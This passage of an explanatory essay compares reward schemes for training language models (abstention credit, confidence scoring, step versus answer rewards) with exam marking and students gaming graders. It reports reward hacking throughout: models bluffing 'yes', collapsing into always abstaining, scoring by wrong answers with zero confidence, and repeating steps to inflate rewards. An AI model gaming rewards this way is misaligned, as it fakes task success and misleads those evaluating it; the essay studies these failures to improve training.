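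The confidence threshold, t, applies again once a group contains an abstention. Suppose a group has R right answers, W wrong ones and some abstentions, and the penalty for a wrong answer is L. An abstention scores 0, so its advantage is positive when the group's mean score is negative, which happens when R is less than L × W. This is the same as saying that the share of right answers among those attempted is below L ÷ (1 + L), or t. That share takes the place of a student's confidence. With one right answer, two wrong ones, one abstention and a penalty of 1, the abstention gets an advantage of +0.30. Under answer matching it would get −0.58.

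Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used this reward, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that gives −1 for everything except a right answer. The results below are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that could consult retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of factual questions.

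| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Trained on right or wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Trained with credit for abstaining over error | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The third model gave far fewer wrong answers than the second, but also fewer right ones. If both could have answered the same questions, about a fifth of the extra abstentions replaced a right answer. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, those abstentions improve the score overall, because abstaining is better than answering whenever the chance of being right is below a half. Without the documents, the third model's accuracy fell slightly after training, from 32.1% to 31.0%, while its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%.

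The amount of credit for abstaining also matters. When Wei and colleagues gave a credit of 0.5 on one of the four sets, abstentions rose from 24.0% to 33.7%, and the share of right answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%.

A strict answer checker did much more damage. When the researchers used a fixed rule instead of a language model to judge answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. False rejections are a likely cause. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a valid answer may fail an exact match because it is missing from the key. If a model is right 70% of the time and the checker rejects 40% of its right answers, the recorded success rate is 42%, and abstaining earns more than answering. Under plain answer matching, right answers would still have earned more on average than wrong ones.

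### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied confidence marking to training. Their model always answers, then states a probability q that the answer is right. The reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

A model that is right with probability p and states that probability as its confidence (q = p) can expect a reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and its true confidence in it. Without the point for correctness, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), and a model could get the maximum of 0 by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence.

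Under some other proper scoring rules, a deliberate error can score higher than an honest attempt, even with that point for a correct answer. The logarithmic rule scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, so its penalties have no limit. A model that has a 50% chance of being right, and reports that confidence honestly, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would score 0 if it deliberately gave a wrong answer and reported zero confidence.

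The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 factual questions, many of which were missing paragraphs needed to answer them. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% with answer matching. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.37 to 0.03. After separate training on 15,000 mathematics problems, accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% with answer matching, and the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

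On unfamiliar kinds of questions, accuracy results were mixed. The model trained on factual questions got 56.2% right, compared with 53.9% for its answer-matching counterpart, but the one trained on mathematics got 50.9%, compared with 52.5% for its counterpart. Calibration improved in both cases, although a gap of more than 0.2 remained.

Much of the benefit is available without changing how a model solves problems. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge the answer-matching model's finished solutions. In mathematics, the second model matched the new method's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this approach requires running two models.

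Calibration also doesn't prevent falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Users who ignore the number will still be misled. Later work has mostly refined the confidence estimate. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward of correctness minus the Brier score, while *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the right-or-wrong label with a target based on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty across possible answers.

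### Better reasoning or fewer answers

The evidence so far suggests that training changes when models answer, with little sign of better reasoning. Wei and colleagues tested this more directly by grading the reasoning in their Llama model's responses. The average score rose from 50.2% before training to 56.6% after training with credit for abstaining. Before training, reasoning scores averaged 92% for right answers, 12.1% for wrong answers and 0% for abstentions. If those scores had stayed the same, the new mix of responses alone would have raised the overall average to 54.4%. Better reasoning within each kind of response could therefore account for only about two points of the increase. Wei and colleagues didn't report the same score for the model whose answers were graded only as right or wrong, so those two points may come from reinforcement learning in general.

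Adding an explicit reward for good reasoning raised the score to 59.1% but slightly worsened the balance of right and wrong answers. Two other ways of combining the rewards lowered the reasoning score. Accuracy on school mathematics, which was not part of the training, hardly changed, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

A penalty for wrong answers can't identify a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning. The solution to 3(x − 2) = x + 6 in which two mistakes cancel still earns full marks. If that method succeeds one time in five, a penalty of 1 makes abstaining the better choice. The penalty therefore discourages unreliable methods, but not invalid shortcuts that usually work.

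A badly chosen penalty can also stop a model from learning, because a model that always abstains gets the same reward every time. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, about 70% of which it could already solve. They rewarded it for right answers and also for saying "I don't know", which works like a penalty for errors. When abstaining earned more reward than answering did on average, by a wide enough margin, every run ended with the model answering at most 20% of the test problems. When answering earned more on average, no run ended this way.

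In the logic-puzzle experiments, the model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of rules. "Yes" earned a guaranteed reward even without a proof. "No" earned a larger reward, but only if the model also listed everything that did follow and a checker accepted the list. When the statement didn't follow, "yes" was therefore a safe bluff, much as "I don't know" is a safe choice when abstaining is rewarded.

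In one set of four runs, the average reward for an honest "no" started at 95% of the reward for the bluff. The model bluffed more at first. Its lists then improved enough for honesty to earn the higher reward, and in all four runs it ended up giving the honest answer on 68% to 85% of such statements. In four control runs, the reward for "no" was random with the same starting average, so better lists did not increase it, and the model ended up bluffing in every run.

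On harder puzzles, training with a slightly lower reward from the start left the model honest at most 47% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov raised this to at least 67% by starting with a large reward for honest attempts and reducing it once the model had improved. A penalty for wrong answers might likewise work best if it starts low and rises as the model learns to solve the problems, but they tested their schedule only on logic puzzles.

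## What marking schemes teach students

AQA, one of the boards that set school exams in England, tells its mathematics examiners how to divide the credit for each question between the answer and the working. *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2H Higher Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) covers an exam that pupils usually take at 16. Examiners award method marks for a correct method that could lead to the right answer. They award accuracy marks for a correct result of such a method, and may infer the method from the result. They also award follow-through marks for correct working after an earlier mistake, and special case marks for a common misreading that still has some mathematical worth.

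In one three-mark question, students must work out whether 90,000 passes 100,000 after rising by 3% and then by 8%. Suppose a student writes "90,000 × 1.03 = 92,700", "92,700 × 1.08 = 99,116" and "No". The first line earns a method mark. The second line earns another, because multiplying by 1.08 is the right step, even though the product should be 100,116. The accuracy mark requires both 100,116 and "Yes", so the student gets 2 out of 3.

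| Script | AQA mark out of 3 | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|
| 92,700, then 100,116, "Yes" | 3 | 1 |
| 92,700, then 99,116, "No" | 2 | 0 |
| 90,000 × 1.11 = 99,900, "No" | 1 (special case) | 0 |
| "Yes" with no working | 0 | 1 |

A bare "Yes" earns nothing on a question that asks for working, but many questions don't ask for it. On those, AQA's examiners normally give full marks for a correct answer alone. If they are unsure whether a correct answer came from a wrong method, they must give the student the benefit of the doubt. GradeMax's *Paper 1H MS* (2025), a copy of a rival board's scheme for the International GCSE, has a similar rule, under which a nearly correct answer without working scores zero.

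Showing working therefore protects students against losing all their marks to a slip. Suppose a question carries three marks, two of them for method, and a student who knows the method makes an arithmetic error one time in five. Writing only the answer earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 marks on average. Writing the working as well earns 2.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. But a student who has reached the right answer by a wrong method does better to leave the working out.

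AQA's sample responses include an example of this. Pupils had to fill a six-section spinner with numbers that met some conditions, then give a probability. The right numbers were 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the right probability was 2/6. A pupil who writes 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 and answers 4/6 gets 2 marks out of 3, earning the follow-through mark because 4/6 is correct for that spinner. A pupil who writes 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and answers 2/6 also gets 2. A pupil who writes 5, 6, 7 and 8, leaves two sections blank and answers 2/6 gets all 3, because nothing on the page is wrong.

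### Physics instructors and the burden of proof

University teachers often mark the same way even when no scheme requires it. Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading student problem solutions*, interviewed 30 physics instructors drawn at random from a pool of 107 in Minnesota. Almost all reported telling students to show their reasoning. Each instructor then scored five solutions to one exam problem from 0 to 10.

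Two of the solutions had the right numerical answer. In one, the student explained the reasoning in detail but made two mistakes that cancelled out. In the other, the student wrote only a few equations, without explanation. Those equations also appeared in the detailed solution, with trivial changes at most, so the second student could have reasoned the same way and made the same mistakes.

Of the thirty instructors, twelve scored the detailed solution higher, thirteen scored the bare one higher, and five scored them equally. By this measure, only 40% gave students a reason to explain their work.

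The researchers analysed six of the interviews closely. These instructors wanted to see reasoning, but they disliked deducting points from work that might be right, and most of them assumed that correct thinking lay behind the bare equations. One gave the bare solution full marks because "it doesn't say anything wrong and it doesn't say anything stupid". Henderson and colleagues describe this as a choice about the burden of proof. An instructor can demand evidence of understanding before giving points, or evidence of misunderstanding before taking them away. Five of the six demanded evidence of misunderstanding, and three of those five scored the bare solution higher.

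The detailed solution contained physics errors, which the researchers had boxed to save time, so instructors who gave it a lower score may have been penalizing the errors rather than the explanation. A third solution, both detailed and correct, would have helped to separate the two. Students who are unsure of their reasoning and can choose whether to write it down still have an incentive to leave it out. Henderson and colleagues predict that such students will learn to do so, but they measured only the marks and did not follow any students.

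Later studies examined how graduate teaching assistants, who do much of the marking in large courses, grade student work. Yerushalmi, Marshman and colleagues studied assistants who were just starting to teach in *Grading Practices and Considerations of Graduate Students*. Henderson, Marshman and colleagues studied how assistants mark introductory and quantum mechanics problems. Both studies build on research suggesting that students become better problem solvers when they have to explain their steps.

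### Homework and tutors that check only the answer

Online homework systems can't give credit for working, because they receive only the final answer. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Granting Multiple Tries* (Kortemeyer, 2014) compared four semesters of a large introductory physics course, which typically had more than 500 students and assigned over 200 homework problems. Students typed in an answer such as "43 m/s", learned at once whether it was right, and could try again without penalty. The number of tries varied by instructor.

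| Tries allowed | Solved | Gave up | Ran out of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 97.0% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 99 | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

Students solved the smallest share of problems when they had the most tries. After the first try or two, the number of problems solved on each further try also fell by a steady proportion, as it would if the chance of success stayed the same. Kortemeyer concludes that students learned nothing from their failed attempts. They could not have been guessing blindly, since a numerical answer has endless possibilities. Kortemeyer thinks many students put numbers into one formula after another and, because nobody graded the derivation, had no written one to go back and correct. Students who scored in the top and bottom halves of the class on exams used their later tries in much the same way.

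This evidence is observational and weaker than it looks in the table. Instructors and textbooks changed between semesters, and only the semester with 99 tries stands out. Students did slightly better with 20 tries than with 12.

The steady decline is also hard to interpret. Students who solve a problem drop out of the count, which leaves a weaker group for the next try, so individual students could be improving while the group's success rate stays flat. Students who give up also leave the group. If 30% of the remaining students solve a problem on each try and 20% give up, the number of new solutions halves each time, as it would if the two percentages were reversed. Kortemeyer mentions this second complication but sets it aside. *Multiple Tries on Trial* (Kortemeyer, 2015) reports that a survey of 74 instructors and users of the homework software found no consensus on how many tries to allow.

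Tutoring software checks smaller steps, but some pupils get past the checks without working out the answers. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) watched 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 learn to draw scatterplots over two lessons. Some pupils entered 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepted a number. Others ticked every box, or kept asking for hints until the program gave them the answer. Baker and colleagues call this "gaming the system". Two observers made 563 observations of the pupils' behaviour, each lasting 20 seconds, and the pupils took a test before and after the lessons.

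Gaming took up 3% of the pupils' time, compared with 11% for off-topic chat, but it was associated with much poorer learning. Its correlation with the final test score was −0.38. The correlation for chat was −0.19, which could easily be due to chance. After controlling for the first test and general achievement, the correlation for gaming was still −0.34.

Pupils who gamed the software also knew less to begin with, so Baker and colleagues compared the eight heaviest gamers with 24 pupils who started equally low and never gamed. The gamers averaged 44% on the final test and the others 68%. With so few gamers, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

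Nobody assigned pupils to game the software, so these figures can't show that gaming caused the poor results. Pupils may have gamed the steps that they found hardest and would have failed anyway. In the retrospective *Gaming the System*, Baker also recalls that the study's original aim was to examine off-task behavior in general, not gaming in particular. *Detection and Analysis of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in ITS*, which examines a different tutoring program, notes that gaming harms some students and not others. The lesson itself also seems to matter, since Baker reports in *Closing the Loop* that pupils game more when the problems lack the extra text that writers usually add to make them interesting.

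### Examinations that ask for more than a choice

The closest thing to an experiment is *Multiple-Choice Exams* (Stanger-Hall, 2012), which compared two sections of a biology course with the same instructor in the same semester. One section, with 282 students in the study, took only multiple-choice exams. The other, with 192, took exams that mixed multiple-choice questions with short answers and other written responses. Students did not know the format when they enrolled. Both sections answered the same 90 multiple-choice questions on the final exam.

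| | Multiple choice only | Mixed format |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 questions | 64.2% | 67.4% |
| 29 questions on higher-level thinking | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| 61 other questions | 66.5% | 68.8% |

The students who had practised writing answers did better even on multiple-choice questions. They got about three more questions right out of 90, and half of that gain came from the 29 harder questions. Both sections studied for about the same time, roughly three hours in an ordinary week, but the mixed section reported more active study methods in three of four surveys. According to Faculty Focus, a website about college teaching, the mixed section rated the grading as much less fair than the other section did.

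Only two sections took part, so a gap of three points could be due to some other difference between them, such as class size or the kind of student who could attend at each hour. Short-answer questions also require students to produce an answer, and Stanger-Hall's results can't show whether partial credit had any effect beyond that.

There is other evidence that students prepare for the exam they expect. *Questions for Assessing Higher-Order Cognitive Skills* cites work by Nolen and Haladyna in which students who expected a multiple-choice exam took notes on facts and details, while those who expected an essay exam concentrated on main ideas.

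The evidence on learning is less consistent. Jensen and colleagues gave one biology section quizzes and exams that relied on memory, and another section questions that called for application and analysis. The second section did better on both kinds of question at the end, although *Testing Effect on High-Level Cognitive Skills* describes the effect as small. *The Greatest Learning Return on Your Pedagogical Investment* found no association across many classes between how demanding the exams were and how much students' higher-level skills improved. However, most of the instructors set undemanding exams, so there was little variation from which to detect an association.

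### Rubrics and the people who use them

Without a shared rubric, markers can disagree widely. The six instructors whom Henderson and colleagues studied closely gave the same bare solution scores from 4 to 10. Jonsson and Svingby (2007) concluded in a review that rubrics make scores more consistent. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, found that markers with a rubric tend to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, though unclear wording is a central concern. AQA's examiners supplement the written scheme by studying real scripts before they start marking and agreeing on how to treat answers the scheme has missed. They refer any unexpected answers that come up later to a lead examiner.

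A rubric can be a bad incentive even when markers agree on how to apply it. Every well-trained AQA examiner should give 3 marks for the half-empty spinner and 2 for the one with a wrong number on it. If students respond to marks as Hou's model responded to rewards, consistent errors matter most, and standardising the markers removes only the random ones.

Critics of rubrics worry that students will write to the criteria. Ellison, in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, reports the argument that rubrics narrow students' approach to learning by encouraging "strategic compliance". The argument is plausible, but Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, found that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience.

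Students may not respond strongly to rubrics. Jonsson and Svingby found that giving students a rubric with little or no training in using it typically has a small effect on their learning, or none. Of the three studies of academic performance that Reddy and Andrade describe, two linked rubrics to better results and one did not. If most students barely change their work when they see the criteria, few can be writing strategically to satisfy them.

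Pupils can still exploit a rubric. When AQA asks for a reason, examiners ignore irrelevant statements beside a correct one but not incorrect statements, so pupils can pad a correct answer without losing marks as long as the padding contains no mistakes. A pupil who explains that a set of probabilities is wrong because they don't add up to 1, and because "the probabilities are not percentages", gets the mark. A pupil who writes that they add up to 0.11 instead of 1 gets nothing, because the total is 1.1.

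Pupils can also earn method marks for fragments of a solution. In a four-mark question in the same paper, they must, in effect, work out whether concrete pouring at 10.9 kilograms per second will reach 20 tonnes in 30 minutes. A pupil who works out 30 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 1.8 gets 2 marks for two correct steps, even if the calculation appears among several failed attempts. The pupil would still need the pouring rate to answer the question. They may have had a half-formed plan, or they may just have been combining numbers from the question.

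### Why a student is not a trained model

All of Baker's pupils used the same software, but observers never saw 76% of them gaming it. Students may have other reasons to do the work, such as curiosity, wanting to please a teacher, or knowing that an exam without hints is coming. A model trained with GRPO has no comparable restraint. Training reinforces any response that earns an above-average reward, whether it came from a loophole or an insight.

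Trained models also get far more chances than students to find a loophole by chance. Kortemeyer's students had a little over 200 problems in a semester, while Hou's figures for one small training run imply 51,200 graded attempts. If a shortcut turns up once in every thousand solutions, a student who tries 200 problems once each has about an 18% chance of ever finding it. The training run would produce it about 50 times and reinforce it whenever it outscored the rest of its group.

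In one respect, students can learn to exploit a grader faster than models, which must produce a shortcut before the grader can reward it. A student can hear about a shortcut from a friend, read a published mark scheme, or compare marks with a classmate who wrote less and scored more.

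## DeepMind's 2022 comparison on school arithmetic problems

AI researchers can compare types of feedback by training copies of one language model with each type. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from Google's laboratory DeepMind, reports the first thorough comparison of this kind on a task in ordinary language. The researchers compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps.

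Newer models have long since replaced those in DeepMind's study. The best of the study's models got 12.7% of the test problems wrong. By early 2025, leading models got about 5% wrong, which was less than the share of faulty questions in the test, as Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues found in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports that even adding irrelevant facts to such problems barely lowers newer models' accuracy. The study is still informative because people checked the reasoning behind right answers from ten differently built systems.

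### Two kinds of feedback

The problems came from GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps and comes with a worked solution written by a person. All the answers are whole numbers, so an answer-matching grader can check them just by comparing text. Uesato and colleagues used 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

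DeepMind's researchers prepared a 70-billion-parameter language model in two ways. In one, they trained it to imitate the worked solutions, which counts as feedback on steps because a person wrote every step. In the other, they used few-shot prompting, which only involved putting five worked examples in the prompt.

Many of the systems then went through expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a filter kept the good ones, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those. The simplest filter was answer matching. The researchers ran five rounds and kept the best model. Unlike GRPO, expert iteration only leaves out bad solutions and doesn't push the model away from them.

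The other filters used a reward model, a second language model that scores solutions. An outcome-trained reward model learns only from answer labels and predicts, after each step, whether the solution will end in the right answer. A process-trained reward model predicts whether all the steps so far are correct, so people have to read the steps to train it.

Of 91 candidates for this work, 21 passed a qualifying test. They marked the first major mistake in each solution, a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. After removing unreliable raters and ambiguous problems, the researchers had 1,560 labeled solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. Because the dataset was small, they built the process-trained reward model on the outcome-trained one, so it had also learned from answer labels.

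In the test, each system again wrote 96 solutions per problem. Systems without a reward model chose an answer by majority vote and returned a random solution that reached it. The others weighted the votes by the reward model's scores and returned the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues measured answer error, the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and trace error. Trace error is the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain at least one wrong step. Two raters checked 200 such correct-answer solutions from each system. The ranges in the table run from the share that both raters faulted to the share that at least one did.

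| Training | Choice of solution | Trace error (range) | Answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, then final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Imitation, then final answers | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
| Few-shot, then final answers | Outcome-trained | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Imitation | Outcome-trained | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
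| Imitation | Process-trained | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Few-shot, then outcome-trained rewards | Outcome-trained | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then outcome-trained rewards | Outcome-trained | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then process-trained rewards | Process-trained | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

The system trained on final answers and the one trained by imitation differed by about one percentage point in answer error. Training on final answers used one to four tokens of human-supplied text per problem, while imitation used hundreds. But nearly a fifth of the final-answer system's right answers contained a bad step, compared with about a ninth for the imitation system. Together, these error rates imply that the final-answer system gave a right answer with sound steps on about 61% of problems, compared with about 69% for the imitation system.

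Training on final answers lowered answer error from 22.3% to 20.2% in a model that had already learned from worked solutions. Trace error rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. On this evidence, answer matching did not improve the model's reasoning steps, but it did not clearly make them worse.

Some of the bad steps are real reasoning errors. In one problem, a baker aims to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model added these up to 55 instead of 65, then subtracted 55 from 120 to get 65. It then treated 65 as the number sold, subtracted again, and got the right shortfall of 55. The two mistakes cancel, as they do in the invalid solution to 3(x − 2) = x + 6.

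Other trace errors are mostly bad English. A model working out how many face masks a man uses wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", but it did the right multiplications. Uesato and colleagues also printed five randomly chosen trace errors, including the bread problem. They would have passed one of the five, which a rater failed for a blank line. A trace error of 19.8% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the right answers were reached by luck.

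Sounder steps brought no visible benefit on a set of unfamiliar pre-algebra questions, where every system had an answer error between 60% and 70%, with no clear pattern by type of feedback. But sounder steps may have helped with abstention. When systems could skip the 30% of problems that the reward model scored lowest, answer error fell about fivefold after imitation, but only threefold after few-shot training on final answers.

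### Why answer labels produced a checker of steps

The system with the lowest trace error, 3.4%, used a reward model trained only on answer labels, which makes it harder to conclude that step labels are better. That system began by imitating worked solutions, but the few-shot version, which did not, still reached 5.5%. Its trace error was 12.4% when filtering used answer matching instead of the outcome-trained reward model.

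Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome-trained reward model's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer labels it was trained on.

Part of this gap is expected. If a solution goes wrong at its fourth step, the answer label marks the first three steps as failures too, whereas the step labels mark them as correct. A reward model given only the three correct steps can't predict the later error, so its scores will tend to match the step labels.

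Foresight doesn't matter at the last step, where the two kinds of label differ only for right answers with a mistake in the working. The reward model still agreed more with the step labels there, so it must have rejected more than half of these solutions. But the comparison used only 162 solutions, and the researchers had chosen problems that the imitation model usually got wrong. A reward model that gave every solution to such problems a low score would also have agreed well with the step labels.

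The fall in trace error is better evidence. For the model trained by imitation, choosing solutions with the outcome-trained reward model reduced trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, even though this measure counts only solutions with right answers. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a reward model than working out the answer. Cobbe and colleagues had suggested something similar after finding that predicting success at every token worked better than judging only the finished solution. However, they also found that a small verifier was still effective with a much larger solver, which suggested to them that verifiers often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics".

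A wrong step in a short arithmetic calculation usually makes the final answer wrong, so labeling answers gives nearly the same information as labeling steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to tasks where bad steps often lead to good outcomes.

In harder mathematics, solutions with right answers often contain errors. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level training to find the first error in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems in MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. These percentages are uncertain because the researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions, on which the experts couldn't agree. But the increase is so steep that a reward model trained on answers to olympiad problems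 would learn from many misleading labels.

### How far the raters agreed

When DeepMind's raters judged solutions with correct answers, they gave the same verdict 87% of the time. Most of these solutions were sound, so two careless raters who passed nearly everything would also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34 out of a possible 1.

The ranges for the first two systems in the table overlap, but they reflect how strict the raters were, not sampling error. Few-shot training on final answers did worse than imitation whether one rater or both had to find a fault. With 200 solutions per system, the 8.4-point gap between the averages is more than twice its standard error. If only faults that both raters found count, the gap shrinks to 3.1 points and could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small to rank the systems between 3.4% and 4.4%.

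### OpenAI's larger comparison

The next major study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), found a clear advantage for step labels. The OpenAI team built reward models from GPT-4 and tested them on the harder MATH problems. Human labelers supplied about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly eighty times as many labels as DeepMind had. The reward model trained on these labels scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. When it picked the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its picks had the right answer.

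It also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. It picked a correct solution from 100 candidates per question 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test on smaller ones. They used the large process-trained model in place of human labelers and trained three small reward models on the same solutions with different labels. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. The large model's single verdict on the whole solution came second, and answer matching came last. Since both of the weaker schemes gave one label per solution, the researchers attribute the difference between them to solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning.

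"Let's Verify Step by Step" suggests that the amount of data explains why DeepMind found so little difference in answer error between step labels and answer labels. In its results, a few step labels worked about as well as many answer labels, and step labels did better only as their number grew.

Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to select among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, and they scored the selections by final answers. Hou's experiments with reversed verdicts showed that a grader's value for selection can differ greatly from its value for training. Later researchers used rubrics to train models against detailed criteria on hard mathematics.

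The advantage of step labels has since become less clear. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find errors in the *ProcessBench* solutions, using a score that balances accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, neither trained on step labels, scored 83.5 and 83.7, while the best reward model trained on them scored 78.3. The reasoning models could write out an analysis before judging, which may account for some of their lead. Feng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers alone and found that its ability to judge steps improved along with its accuracy at solving problems, and often improved first. But when models judged their own solutions to very hard problems, fewer than 10% of the solutions they approved were correct.

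Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) provide theoretical support for this finding in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They prove that learning from a total reward doesn't require vastly more data than learning from step rewards, provided the data cover the relevant steps well. But the proof assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards, so a bad step always lowers it. Answer matching breaks this assumption whenever two mistakes cancel and leave the final answer correct.

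### Mixing step and answer rewards in a small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, returned to GSM8K with GRPO and a model of only half a billion parameters. Their step reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched one in the worked solution, with a penalty for running more than 50% over its length. They mixed it with answer matching in different proportions:

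reward = λ × share of matching steps + (1 − λ) × answer match

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also judged whether the reasoning held together on 45 of the test questions.

| Weight on steps (λ) | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% | 40% |
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |

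Rewarding steps alone gave the most right answers but the least valid reasoning. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that this training improved both. The solutions were off in length by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 after training on answers alone, and they often repeated steps or contradicted themselves. A reward for matching calculations doesn't check whether the sentences between them make sense. A model with two right steps and one wrong one can also raise its share of right steps from 2/3 to 4/5 by repeating the right ones, until the length penalty applies.

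Even training only on steps encouraged correct answers, because the last calculation in a worked solution usually produces the answer. When a tenth of the reward was for the answer itself, the model's accuracy fell by 2.6 points, but its reasoning was valid on 27 of the 45 questions instead of 10.

Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once. Hou's repeated runs under identical conditions differed by up to 3.8 points, so the dip at λ = 0.1 may be noise. The ten-point gap between rewarding only steps and rewarding only answers is less likely to be noise.

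## Whether training on answers alone improves reasoning

Neither DeepMind's experiment nor the one by Palandye and colleagues produced any evidence that training on answers alone improves reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that it does, with a proof about GRPO and an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model. Both respond to earlier results suggesting that this training only helps a model find solutions it could already write.

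### Solving a problem at least once

Those results come from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training by Pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows roughly how many problems are within the model's reach at all. To estimate it, researchers sample n solutions to a problem, count the c right answers and calculate

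Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K solutions out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all K chosen solutions are wrong.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
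| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training on answers alone nearly tripled one model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the untrained model solved more problems when both had 256 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, the untrained model solved 23 at least once. Another version of the model, also trained on answers, solved 19, all of which the untrained model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more likely to follow reasoning paths it already had, but adds no new ones and loses some old ones.

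Wen and colleagues object that Pass@K counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of hitting the answer to a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Flawed reasoning can also produce the right answer. On an AIME problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) assumed that the rhombus was a square. It then put the intersection of the diagonals on the curve, although the problem places it at the origin. It still got the right answer, 480.

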